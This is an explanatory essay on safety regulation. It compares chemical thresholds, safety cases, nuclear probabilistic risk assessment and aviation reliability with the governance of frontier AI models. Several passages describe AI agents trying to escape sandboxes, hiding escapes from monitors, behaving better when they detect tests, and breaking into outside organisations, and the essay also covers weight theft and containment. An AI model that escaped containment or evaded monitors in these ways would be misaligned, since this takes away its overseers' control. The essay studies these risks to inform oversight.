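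The directive lists hazardous substances and sets a lower and an upper quantity threshold for most of them. The operator of a site above the lower threshold must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. Above the upper threshold, the operator must also prepare an emergency plan and submit a safety report showing that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them. The operator must review the report at least every five years. If the measures are seriously deficient, the authorities must stop the site from operating. A rule that American regulators introduced in 1992, also prompted by Bhopal, likewise applies above set quantities.

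The thresholds vary enormously with the substance. The upper one is 25 tonnes for chlorine, 0.75 tonnes for phosgene and 0.15 tonnes for MIC. Tank E610 alone held more than 250 times that last amount. A company cannot escape by holding a little of everything, because the operator has to add up the fractions. If a site holds quantities q₁, q₂ and so on of similar substances with thresholds Q₁, Q₂ and so on, the duties apply when

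q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

For example, a site with 15 tonnes of chlorine (0.6 of chlorine's upper threshold) and 0.375 tonnes of phosgene (0.5 of phosgene's) has a total of 1.1. Because this is more than 1, the site is above the upper threshold, although neither chemical is on its own.

Thresholds also give companies a reason to hold smaller stocks of hazardous chemicals, which is roughly what Kletz wanted. A company might, for example, cut its stock of MIC to avoid writing a safety report.

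### The safety case, from Piper Alpha to Nimrod

A safety report of this kind is close to what British engineers call a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The British nuclear and chemical industries used safety cases before a disaster at sea made them much more prominent.

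On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. The fire then burst the pipelines that brought gas from other platforms, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator be required to submit a safety case, and British law required one from 1992.

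A safety case requires a company to find its own hazards and argue that its precautions are good enough, whereas detailed rules require it to show that it followed them. For example, the operator of an offshore platform might claim that the crew could survive a gas fire, argue that their shelter withstands the fire for longer than an evacuation takes, and cite fire tests and timed drills as evidence. A regulator can then challenge any part of this, for instance by asking whether the drills took place at night.

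Critics say that companies turn safety cases into paperwork. Their best example is a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, which should have revealed that leaking fuel could reach a very hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and that BAE had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to use the safety case to document what they already believed.

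Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that a competent one would have found the fault. Haddon-Cave's recommendations are largely consistent with this view. He wanted to keep the method but rename the documents "risk cases", make them short and readable, and have the people who run the equipment write them. The reply is reasonable, but anyone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and shorter documents won't change that. The method also needs a reviewer who tries to prove the author wrong and has the power to reject the case.

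### Thresholds for AI models

The European Union's AI Act contains something very similar to a threshold quantity. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer then takes on extra duties. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

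As with chemicals, the threshold only has to identify whom to examine, so it does not need to measure danger exactly. Computing power is a sensible choice because a developer can count it before training ends, and models trained with more of it are generally more capable.

Computing power is still a much worse measure of a model's danger than weight is of a chemical's. A tonne of MIC is as poisonous now as it was in 1984, but the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then in three years a developer could match today's 10²⁵-operation model with a twenty-seventh of the computing power, well below the threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to reason. The threshold is also the same for every kind of model, though a small model trained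 on biological data could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. The Seveso directive, by contrast, sets different thresholds for chlorine and MIC.

Thresholds also give AI companies a different incentive. A chemical company gets below its threshold by keeping less poison on its site, whereas an AI company can do so by using a more efficient algorithm, which may leave the model just as dangerous.

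OpenAI has suggested measuring ability more directly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want shared capability thresholds, with companies showing that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each one. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and on other evaluations. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better.

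OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom notes that outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. At a chemical plant, by contrast, an inspector can check the company's figures by measuring the level in the tank.

A second question is when the duties begin. Under the Seveso directive they depend on what is on the site, even if the company has sold none of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models with systemic risk under the European law, applies its risk assessments to models the company has released. In some cases it also applies them to models the company uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get round oversight. But the agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September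 2026 was still in training, so duties that begin only at release would come too late for that sort of accident.

### Can developers leave the hazard out?

Kroll and colleagues argue that designing hazards out of a system is better than controlling them, and that AI research pays too little attention to this approach. The closest AI counterpart to keeping less of a dangerous chemical on site is to leave dangerous material, such as detailed instructions for growing pathogens, out of a model's training data. A model trained only to refuse may still reveal such instructions in response to a clever prompt, but a model that never learned them cannot. Developers can also withhold passwords and the ability to run code from an agent that only needs to summarise documents.

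These measures work best when nobody needs the hazard itself. MIC suited Kletz's method because farmers wanted carbaryl and had no use for MIC. But customers pay for many of the AI abilities that worry people, such as finding flaws in software, which helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. In this respect, frontier models are more like the petrol at Buncefield than the MIC at Bhopal. Kletz's advice for Buncefield was to keep other people at a distance, which does not help with software.

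A capable model may regain some abilities by working out part of the knowledge its developer removed, or by finding it with a search tool. A company can withhold tools much more precisely than knowledge, since it can check which accounts an agent can access.

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) discuss a more ambitious kind of "safe-by-design" system, for which developers would have mathematical proof that the model behaves safely within set limits. They found few examples of such guarantees for frontier models. This approach also differs from Kletz's idea, because someone who does without a tank of MIC does not have to prove anything about how the tank behaves.

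### Copies and containment

A company that cannot remove a hazard has to contain it. With AI, the company has to contain both the running model and its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

OpenAI changed its rules for running models considerably in 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it should train frontier models without live internet access and that nobody should rely on sandboxes alone. It puts several barriers between the models and the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It can also stop its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. At Bhopal, by contrast, the refrigeration, one of the plant's safeguards, had been off for almost three years. OpenAI's measures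 reduce the chance of an escape, but they are containment rather than inherent safety, because the model can still attack computers and the safeguards have to keep working.

Containing the weights is harder, because a thief can copy them while leaving the original in place, and every further copy is just as capable. At Bhopal, almost nothing was left to leak once 40 tonnes of MIC had left the tank, and the cloud thinned as it spread. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it in another country and strip out its training to refuse dangerous requests. No emergency service can remove the copies, and the company may not even know about the theft.

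A model's size gives some protection against theft. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, a thief could copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights in a little over two hours. If the company limited traffic leaving the computers that store the weights to a million bits a second, copying would take about three months, and somebody would have time to notice the theft. But this works only while the weights stay on computers that the company controls, and a developer that releases its weights openly gives up containment.

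Union Carbide could have reduced the harm at Bhopal after the gas escaped by sounding the siren and telling the hospital what the gas was. AI developers can do much less after a model's weights are stolen, so most of their effort has to go into preventing the first copy, or into not creating a model that would be catastrophic in the wrong hands.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI companies already have written policies for dangerous models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these as protocols for keeping risks at an acceptable level, and traces the idea to METR's 2023 proposal. To make a safety case, a company has to go beyond describing the procedure it will follow and argue that a particular model is safe enough.

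In 2024, Wasil and colleagues described the evidence that affirmative safety would require from AI developers. As an example of a risk limit, they suggested 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. The evidence would cover a model's behaviour, its internal workings and how the developer trained it. For internal workings, they describe a demanding test in which testers prepare two models that give identical answers, one of which follows instructions only when it detects signs that someone is watching. The developer must distinguish the two by examining only their internal workings. They wrote that research on the inner workings of models had not yet produced any findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

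OpenAI moved towards safety cases after the incidents of summer 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. This documentation is less than a full safety case, which is the ideal OpenAI is working towards. The company admits that it will be hard to make a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

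The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed precautions. Developers should stop rewarding models for cheating on their tasks. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop training if this exceeds a set limit. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. A monitoring system should alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before a dangerous action does harm. The guidelines do not cover the use of models after training.

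These precautions would be evidence in a safety case, but a safety case also needs an argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list but doubts that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of dangers that somebody has already thought of. He also wants companies to record an incident whenever a model *attempts* something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This would fill a gap like the one in the Navy's landing records, which left out wrong settings that somebody had corrected in time.

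The Nimrod's engineers had 30 years of flights to reassure them, but that record was a poor substitute for inspecting the pipes. An AI company has even less evidence about a new model, and it has to rewrite its safety argument every few months, which gives a busy team an incentive to copy the last one. Kroll and colleagues describe the result in other industries, where people carry out risk management for its own sake and it no longer reduces risk.

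A sceptical reader is the best protection against this. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, to review each case, and wants each of them to have a veto. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Several vetoes are better than one, but all the veto holders work for the company that wants to train the model. British regulators, by contrast, could reject an offshore operator's safety case and keep the platform shut.

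## Reactor risk estimates: can the probability of an AI disaster be calculated?

A safety case argues that a system is safe enough, and nuclear engineers often express that standard as a number. They calculate how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged, and the regulator compares the result with a target. Some people want AI developers to do something similar. Reactors have run long enough for researchers to compare the calculations with the accidents that have happened.

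### How the calculation works

Probabilistic risk assessment calculates the probability of an accident from the failure rates of parts and the sequences of failures that lead to the accident. Analysts start with an initiating event, such as the loss of a plant's outside electricity supply, and list the safety systems that then have to work. For each system they draw a fault tree, which traces its failure back to the valves, pumps, switches or people that could cause it. Then they multiply the probabilities along each sequence and add the results.

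Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years. A diesel generator should then start, and if it doesn't, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam should keep the core cool. Each of them fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are unrelated, the core will suffer damage at a rate of

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

This is once in 100,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

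Now suppose that once in 5,000 years a flood cuts the outside power and also wrecks both the generator and the pump. The rate becomes

0.00001 + 0.0002 = 0.00021 a year

or about once in 4,800 reactor-years, 21 times as often as before. Almost all of the risk now comes from the flood. Making the generator and the pump ten times as reliable would barely change the total. The two parts of the sum also differ in quality, because engineers can count how often generators fail to start, but nobody has 5,000 years of flood records for the site.

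The physicist Suvrat Raju gives a real example in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014). In March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. If each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would be roughly one in 100 billion.

Analysts do try to include common causes, but they often have to guess how likely these are. Devanney, who criticises the method on his blog, describes how they ask a group of experts for the probability of an event that may never have happened, then combine the answers. Sometimes the answers differ by a factor of 1,000. He thinks whoever picks the experts can get almost any result.

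### The Reactor Safety Study

The first estimates were crude. According to Raju, General Electric claimed in 1966 that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic failure each year. The company assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail once in 100 years, and multiplied the three probabilities.

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce a more rigorous estimate of the risk of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he planned to use fault trees, more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data to add up the probabilities of the many chains of failures that could lead to such an accident. The study took three years and cost $3 million. It came out in 1975 and is usually known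 by its report number, WASH-1400.

WASH-1400 estimated that a reactor would suffer core damage once in 20,000 years. It also considered it significant that about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation had passed without any fuel melting. Raju objects that this proved nothing. Even if the true rate had been once in 1,000 years, 20 times the estimate, the chance of 200 reactor-years without a meltdown would have been 82 per cent.

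Some officials had wanted to use fault trees to compare meltdowns with other disasters and so prove that reactors were safe. According to a history by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the study's executive summary presented the low probabilities more confidently than the limited data justified. In 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary's "soothing tones".

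In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the commission's response. The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and accepted that the study's peer review had been inadequate. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and the accident involved both. According to the NRC's history, this rescued the study's reputation. WASH-1400 had identified the likely causes of a meltdown much better than its critics had acknowledged, but this did not make its estimate of the total risk any more reliable.

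### What the safety goals mean

In 1986 the NRC published safety goals for reactors, two of them numerical. For people living near a plant, the risk of dying promptly from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk of dying in other accidents. Their risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. Many commenters from the industry had thought 1 per cent more appropriate.

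For example, if other accidents kill 5 in every 10,000 people a year, the first goal allows reactor accidents to add a risk of 5 in 10 million a year. Wasil and colleagues warn in a footnote against misreading the goal as allowing a plant to have a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal accident.

The NRC separately wants the *calculated* frequency of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and that of a large release of radioactive material to be below 1 in a million. A reactor that only just met the core-damage target would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of core damage in 40 years of operation. With about 400 such reactors in the world, core damage would occur roughly once every 25 years. Core damage does not necessarily kill anyone, because a plant's barriers can hold, as they did at Three Mile Island.

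According to the NRC, the safety goals were not a regulation but did influence its later decisions, such as whether existing plants had to make improvements. The accuracy of the calculations therefore matters. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* criticizes them for assuming that plants always comply with safety requirements, although owners report more than a thousand violations a year. The calculations also assume that plants have no design problems, although hundreds are discovered every year.

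The Union of Concerned Scientists also points to two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same owner and the same Westinghouse design. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two. An error of that size could easily move a plant from one side of the NRC's target to the other.

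### Comparing the predictions with the record

Raju counted only commercial reactors and found eight that had suffered a significant meltdown of fuel by the end of 2012: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. The world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by then, so there had been about one core-damage accident for every 1,906 reactor-years. If Fukushima counts as one accident, there were six, or about one for every 2,541 reactor-years.

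Multiplying the predicted rates by the same 15,247 reactor-years gives the number of accidents each prediction implies:

| Source of the rate | Core damage per reactor-year | Accidents expected by the end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| NRC target | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 |
| WASH-1400 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.8 |
| Areva, for its new EPR reactor | 7 in 10 million | 0.01 |
| Actual record | 1 in 1,906 to 1 in 2,541 | 8 or 6 |

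Bad luck could explain some of the gap. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of exactly *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years is

P(n) = (λT)ⁿ × e^(−λT) / n!

At the NRC's target rate, this formula gives only about one chance in 200 of six or more accidents. So the world's reactors, taken together, were very probably less safe than the American target requires. But the target was for American reactors, and only one of the eight was American, so the record is poor evidence that American plants missed it.

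Raju's main argument is about the much lower accident rates that manufacturers give for new designs. He used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. He first treated all accident rates as equally likely, then calculated how probable each one was given the accidents that had happened. Even when he counted Fukushima as one accident, the probability that the true rate was as low as Areva's figure was about 3 in a billion billion. He warns against taking such numbers literally, but thinks no reasonable change in the assumptions would make the manufacturers' claims credible.

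To allow for the possibility that new reactors are safer than old ones, Raju let safety improve steadily as the industry gained experience, and the probability was still only about one in 100 billion. However, he assumed that safety had improved by a factor of 50 at most, whereas Areva's figure is more than 500 times better than the historical average, so his model excluded most of the claimed improvement from the start. Raju has good evidence that past reactors were far less safe than Areva says its new ones are, but weaker evidence about the new ones.

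Areva's figure is also practically impossible to confirm. At 7 accidents in 10 million reactor-years, 400 reactors would have to run for more than 3,500 years to have one accident on average. If the calculation omitted something important, the first sign might be an accident. Raju gives the example of Boeing, which estimated that the batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000.

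Raju also asks whether the industry believes its own numbers. India capped compensation for a nuclear accident at about 25 billion rupees. Officials had claimed a core-damage rate of one in 10 million a year for reactors at Kudankulam in southern India. At that rate, insuring one reactor for the full amount should cost about 2,500 rupees a year, which is very little for a power station. Yet foreign suppliers refused to accept even this limited liability. Using the historical accident rate, he estimates that the expected cost of accidents as expensive as Fukushima is about a tenth of the price of electricity, which would explain the refusal. The suppliers might also have feared unpredictable courts or a government that ignored the cap, so their refusal does not show what probability they had in mind. But it is reasonable to be suspicious of a company that calls a risk negligible and refuses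 liability for it.

### Objections to counting accidents

Critics say these statistics pool very different reactors. Chernobyl's reactor had a dangerous flaw that an American pressurised-water reactor does not share, and the industry changed its designs and procedures after each major accident, so the critics see no fixed population of reactors from which to calculate a rate. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, reply that drivers and companies also differ and learn from their mistakes, yet insurers still find stable patterns among them. This is a fair reply for small accidents, but insurers usually have far more than six or eight cases.

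Another objection is that many risk assessments cover only normal operation, or only failures that begin inside the plant, so it is unfair to compare them with an accident record that includes a tsunami. But if an assessment is limited in this way, a regulator cannot use it to estimate the total risk either.

The dispute over how to count Fukushima is easier to settle. Raju says its three meltdowns have to count separately because all three reactors also contributed to the total reactor-years. He is right when calculating the average rate of meltdowns per reactor. But the three meltdowns had one cause, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence about reactor safety. An analyst judging how confident to be in the rate should therefore count Fukushima once. Raju did the calculation both ways and reached the same conclusion.

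The definition of an accident makes a much bigger difference. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) estimates the probability of an accident somewhere in the world in five randomly chosen years. The estimate is 14 per cent for an accident at level 7, the top of the official scale, and 67 per cent for one at level 4 or above.

*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) measures accidents by their cost in dollars instead of the official scale, adding $6 million for each death. It covers 216 events at reactors, fuel plants and waste stores, counting Fukushima as one. It estimates that a fleet of 388 reactors has a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. That is roughly one per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years, far rarer than Raju's core-damage accidents, because most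 meltdowns cost much less than Fukushima.

They found that costly accidents had become less frequent since the 1970s, with a marked fall after Chernobyl. Rose and Sweeting (2016), who estimated one core-melt accident in 3,704 reactor-years, found little or no sign that the industry had learned from experience. These findings are compatible, since an industry can get better at preventing costly accidents without a visible change in meltdowns, which are too rare to reveal anything but a very large trend.

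Wheatley and his colleagues also found that the costs of accidents since 1980 follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. They estimate α at about 0.55, so accidents costing at least ten times as much are only about three and a half times as rare. When α is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, and one new disaster can cost more than all earlier ones combined. According to estimates in Hakner (2016), *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost five times as much as all the other events combined.

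Estimates that depend on two accidents are fragile. In the 2015 draft, which covered 174 events, Fukushima was the most costly accident and had a 50 per cent chance of repeating within 50 years. In the later data, Chernobyl was the most costly, and the period for a repeat of Fukushima had grown to between 60 and 150 years. The researchers had only added events and revised the costs; no reactor had melted down in the meantime.

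According to Hakner, they want regulators to use these statistics alongside probabilistic risk assessment, which seems sensible. An assessment can show which pump to replace, while the accident record provides a check on the assessment's estimate of total risk.

### Risk limits for AI

The 2024 proposal for affirmative safety by Wasil and colleagues relies on similar limits, set by regulators. Besides the limit for biological weapons, their illustrative examples include 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

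Unlike the nuclear figures, these limits have no unit of exposure. The limit of 1 in 100,000 could apply to each model, each company or each year. If ten companies each ran that risk every year for 20 years, the total risk would be about 1 in 500. A regulator would also have to define the event. Agreeing that misinformation has seriously threatened a democracy is much harder than agreeing that a reactor core has melted.

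A developer could then try to build up the risk from its parts. Suppose a company gives its AI agents 10 million tasks a year, and in one task in 10,000 an agent tries to break out of its sandbox. The sandbox fails once in 100 attempts, and a monitoring program misses one escape in 100. The expected number of undetected escapes is

10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year

or one every ten years. But an agent clever enough to find a hole in the sandbox is probably also good at hiding what it has done. If the monitor misses half of the *successful* escapes, there will be five undetected escapes a year, 50 times as many. Here the common cause is the agent's own ability, which the company is trying to increase.

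A company can measure some of these numbers by counting attempted escapes in its logs and hiring people to attack its sandbox and monitor. This would help it decide which barrier to strengthen first. But all of the numbers may change with the next model, and the measurements would understate the risk if agents behaved better when they detected a test. The calculation also gives only the probability of an escape. To estimate the probability of a disaster, the company would need to know what an escaped agent would do and whether anyone could stop it, and the few escapes so far provide very little evidence about either.

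AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of probability estimates. They test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack, and add safeguards if it can. A company can test for a capability before release, but it cannot test for a probability of 1 in 100,000. In safety engineering terms, a capability threshold identifies a hazard but does not measure the risk. A model that crosses the threshold could pose a large risk or a tiny one, depending on who uses it and how well the safeguards work.

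In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a study for the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan compares this approach with those used in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. In those industries, government agencies commonly weigh risks against benefits to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies must then show that their products are safe enough, and outside inspectors check them repeatedly. Özcan finds that AI companies mostly govern themselves, watching for a loosely defined condition and perhaps taking a loosely defined action in response. The European Union's AI Act now places legal duties on developers of the largest models, but its computing threshold does not set a limit on risk either.

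The lack of a numerical limit is probably the less serious of these problems. A government could set a limit tomorrow, but no AI company could currently show that it had met that limit. An inspector could still check whether a company had applied the safeguards it promised.

### The 25 per cent estimate

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" with AI at 25 per cent, according to an opinion article on Common Dreams. It is meaningless to compare this figure with the NRC's 1 in 10,000 and conclude that AI is 2,500 times as dangerous as a reactor.

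The NRC's figure is for one defined event at one reactor in one year. Analysts derive it from a list of accident sequences, so a critic who finds an omitted flood or a wrong failure rate can redo the calculation. Amodei's figure is his degree of belief about the future of a whole technology, not the result of a calculation that others could repeat. In the form quoted, it has no date and no definition of "really badly", and it presumably reflects his guesses about politics and human behaviour as well as about machines.

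Comparing the two figures is misleading even in the same units, because a melted core may hurt nobody, while the 25 per cent is an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation. If that estimate applied to the next 20 years, it would be about 1.4 per cent a year for the whole world. About 400 reactors that only just met the NRC's target would together have a 4 per cent chance of core damage each year, so a direct comparison would make reactors seem the greater danger.

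Amodei's estimate still has some value. He knows a great deal about the technology and has no obvious commercial reason to frighten his customers. People regularly have to act on expert judgement when there are no statistics, and if he is even roughly right, the risk is far too high to ignore. But a regulator cannot use his figure to tell whether a particular safeguard has reduced the risk, which it needs to know before approving a model.

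### Khlaaf's criticism

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf thinks that AI companies use the language of nuclear safety without accepting its strict requirements. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), she points out that Sam Altman called for licences like those of nuclear operators while complaining that the EU's AI Act would over-regulate his company's existing products. In nuclear engineering, she writes, small failures matter because they can combine into a catastrophe, so regulators examine everything from the software to the concrete. She argues that an industry that cannot measure or control the harms its products already cause, such as discrimination and disinformation, has no basis for claiming that it can manage an extinction risk.

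She also thought companies used talk of extinction to distract governments from these existing harms. She argued that the physics of nuclear catastrophe was well understood, whereas nobody had scientific evidence of how or when an AI with general human abilities would arise.

It was reasonable in 2023 to call the dangers of autonomous AI hypothetical, but it no longer is, because in 2026 AI agents broke into outside organisations without anyone telling them to. Her criticism of the companies' methods holds up much better. Engineers can still describe how a reactor's parts lead to a meltdown far more completely than an AI developer can describe how a model's parts lead to an attack. She was probably too optimistic when she claimed that AI companies could use nuclear methods at any time. Those methods would work for the servers, access controls and ordinary software around a model, but nobody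 can look up a failure rate for a model's judgement.

The usual reply is that a rough estimate is better than none. A company that releases a model without estimating its risk still implicitly judges that risk acceptable, and putting a number on the risk makes that judgment visible. Raju quotes some defenders of reactor risk assessments who concede that the results are "not thought to represent the true risks" but value them as a basis for technical discussion between the industry and its regulator. The history of WASH-1400 supports their view, since the study drew attention to small leaks and operator error four years before the Three Mile Island accident.

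The study also shows how rough estimates do harm, because its team put the low probabilities in the summary without making clear how uncertain they were. Rough estimates are useful for comparing safeguards or finding the assumption that matters most, but it is dangerous to use them to decide whether a system is safe enough. A company that needs an estimate below 1 in 100,000 can usually find an expert whose guess is low enough. An AI company could avoid much of this harm by leaving out the reassuring overall probability and publishing its whole chain of reasoning, with a range for each number and a note of which ones are guesses.

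## Jetliners: how aviation came to know that it is safe

Aviation also has a numerical safety target, and airliners fly enough hours that people can compare the target with the record. For large passenger aircraft, regulators want a catastrophic failure of a critical system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this target is less extreme than it sounds. If one system failed at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over a 30-year life, and every aircraft has many critical systems.

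No manufacturer can prove by testing that a new airliner meets this target. Airliners seem to meet it, so the industry must have used another method to find out that they are safe. AI companies might or might not be able to copy that method.

### Why testing cannot prove it

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After T hours without a failure, engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have given such a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

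e^(−λT) = 0.05, which is λ ≈ 3/T

If a system runs for 3,000 hours without failing, engineers can conclude only that it probably fails less than once in 1,000 hours. To show that it probably fails less than once in a billion hours, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Testing many copies at once helps, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years to see one fail. Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

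Littlewood and Strigini get a similar answer from Bayes' theorem. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for *T* hours without failing, the chance that it will run another *t* hours without failing is *T*/(*T* + *t*). A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand. Anyone more confident than that must have evidence besides the test.

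Finding and repairing faults along the way does not solve the problem. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time.

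Another idea is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the answer most versions give. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. Backup hardware can fail together too. John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, opens *When Failure is an Option* (2009) with a British Airways jumbo jet that flew into volcanic ash near Java on the night of 24 June 1982 and lost all four engines. The crew restarted them at a lower altitude and landed safely.

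The limit on testing varies between systems. If a program needs to respond only once a day but testers can run it ten times a second, the test would take about 16 months by Butler and Finelli's formula. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. But a flight control computer reads its inputs ten or more times a second for the whole flight, so testers gain little by speeding it up.

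Regulators responded by asking manufacturers to follow good practice in writing and checking the software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they once summed up this approach as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepting other, insufficient evidence. Some readers called that a caricature. Both sides agree that good practice improves software, but nobody has measured by how much, so an inspector cannot calculate a failure rate from a record of good practice.

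### Downer's explanation

Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that near-perfect reliability ought to be impossible, and that jetliners are the only technology that demonstrably seems to have achieved it. He explains how in a shorter essay, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*.

Every test and model simplifies the world. To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to allow for anything that might happen once in 10,000 hours, such as an unusual kind of corrosion or an odd combination of inputs. Making it ten times as reliable means allowing for events ten times as rare. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, they have very likely missed something important. Downer calls the resulting failures "rational accidents", partly because the engineers had good reasons for their mistaken beliefs and partly because it is rational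 to expect such mistakes.

A rational accident needs only one fact about the world that nobody knew, whereas the accidents in Perrow's theory require several failures to interact. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) develops the idea through the case of Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988.

Downer thinks the industry got past the limits of testing by learning from failures over several decades. Engineers calculated and measured what they could, then used each accident and near miss to find what their models had left out. This took money and companies willing to accept blame. Manufacturers also had to keep their designs stable. Lessons from one airliner still apply to the next if the two are mostly alike, so manufacturers delayed or gave up new materials and layouts that promised a commercial advantage.

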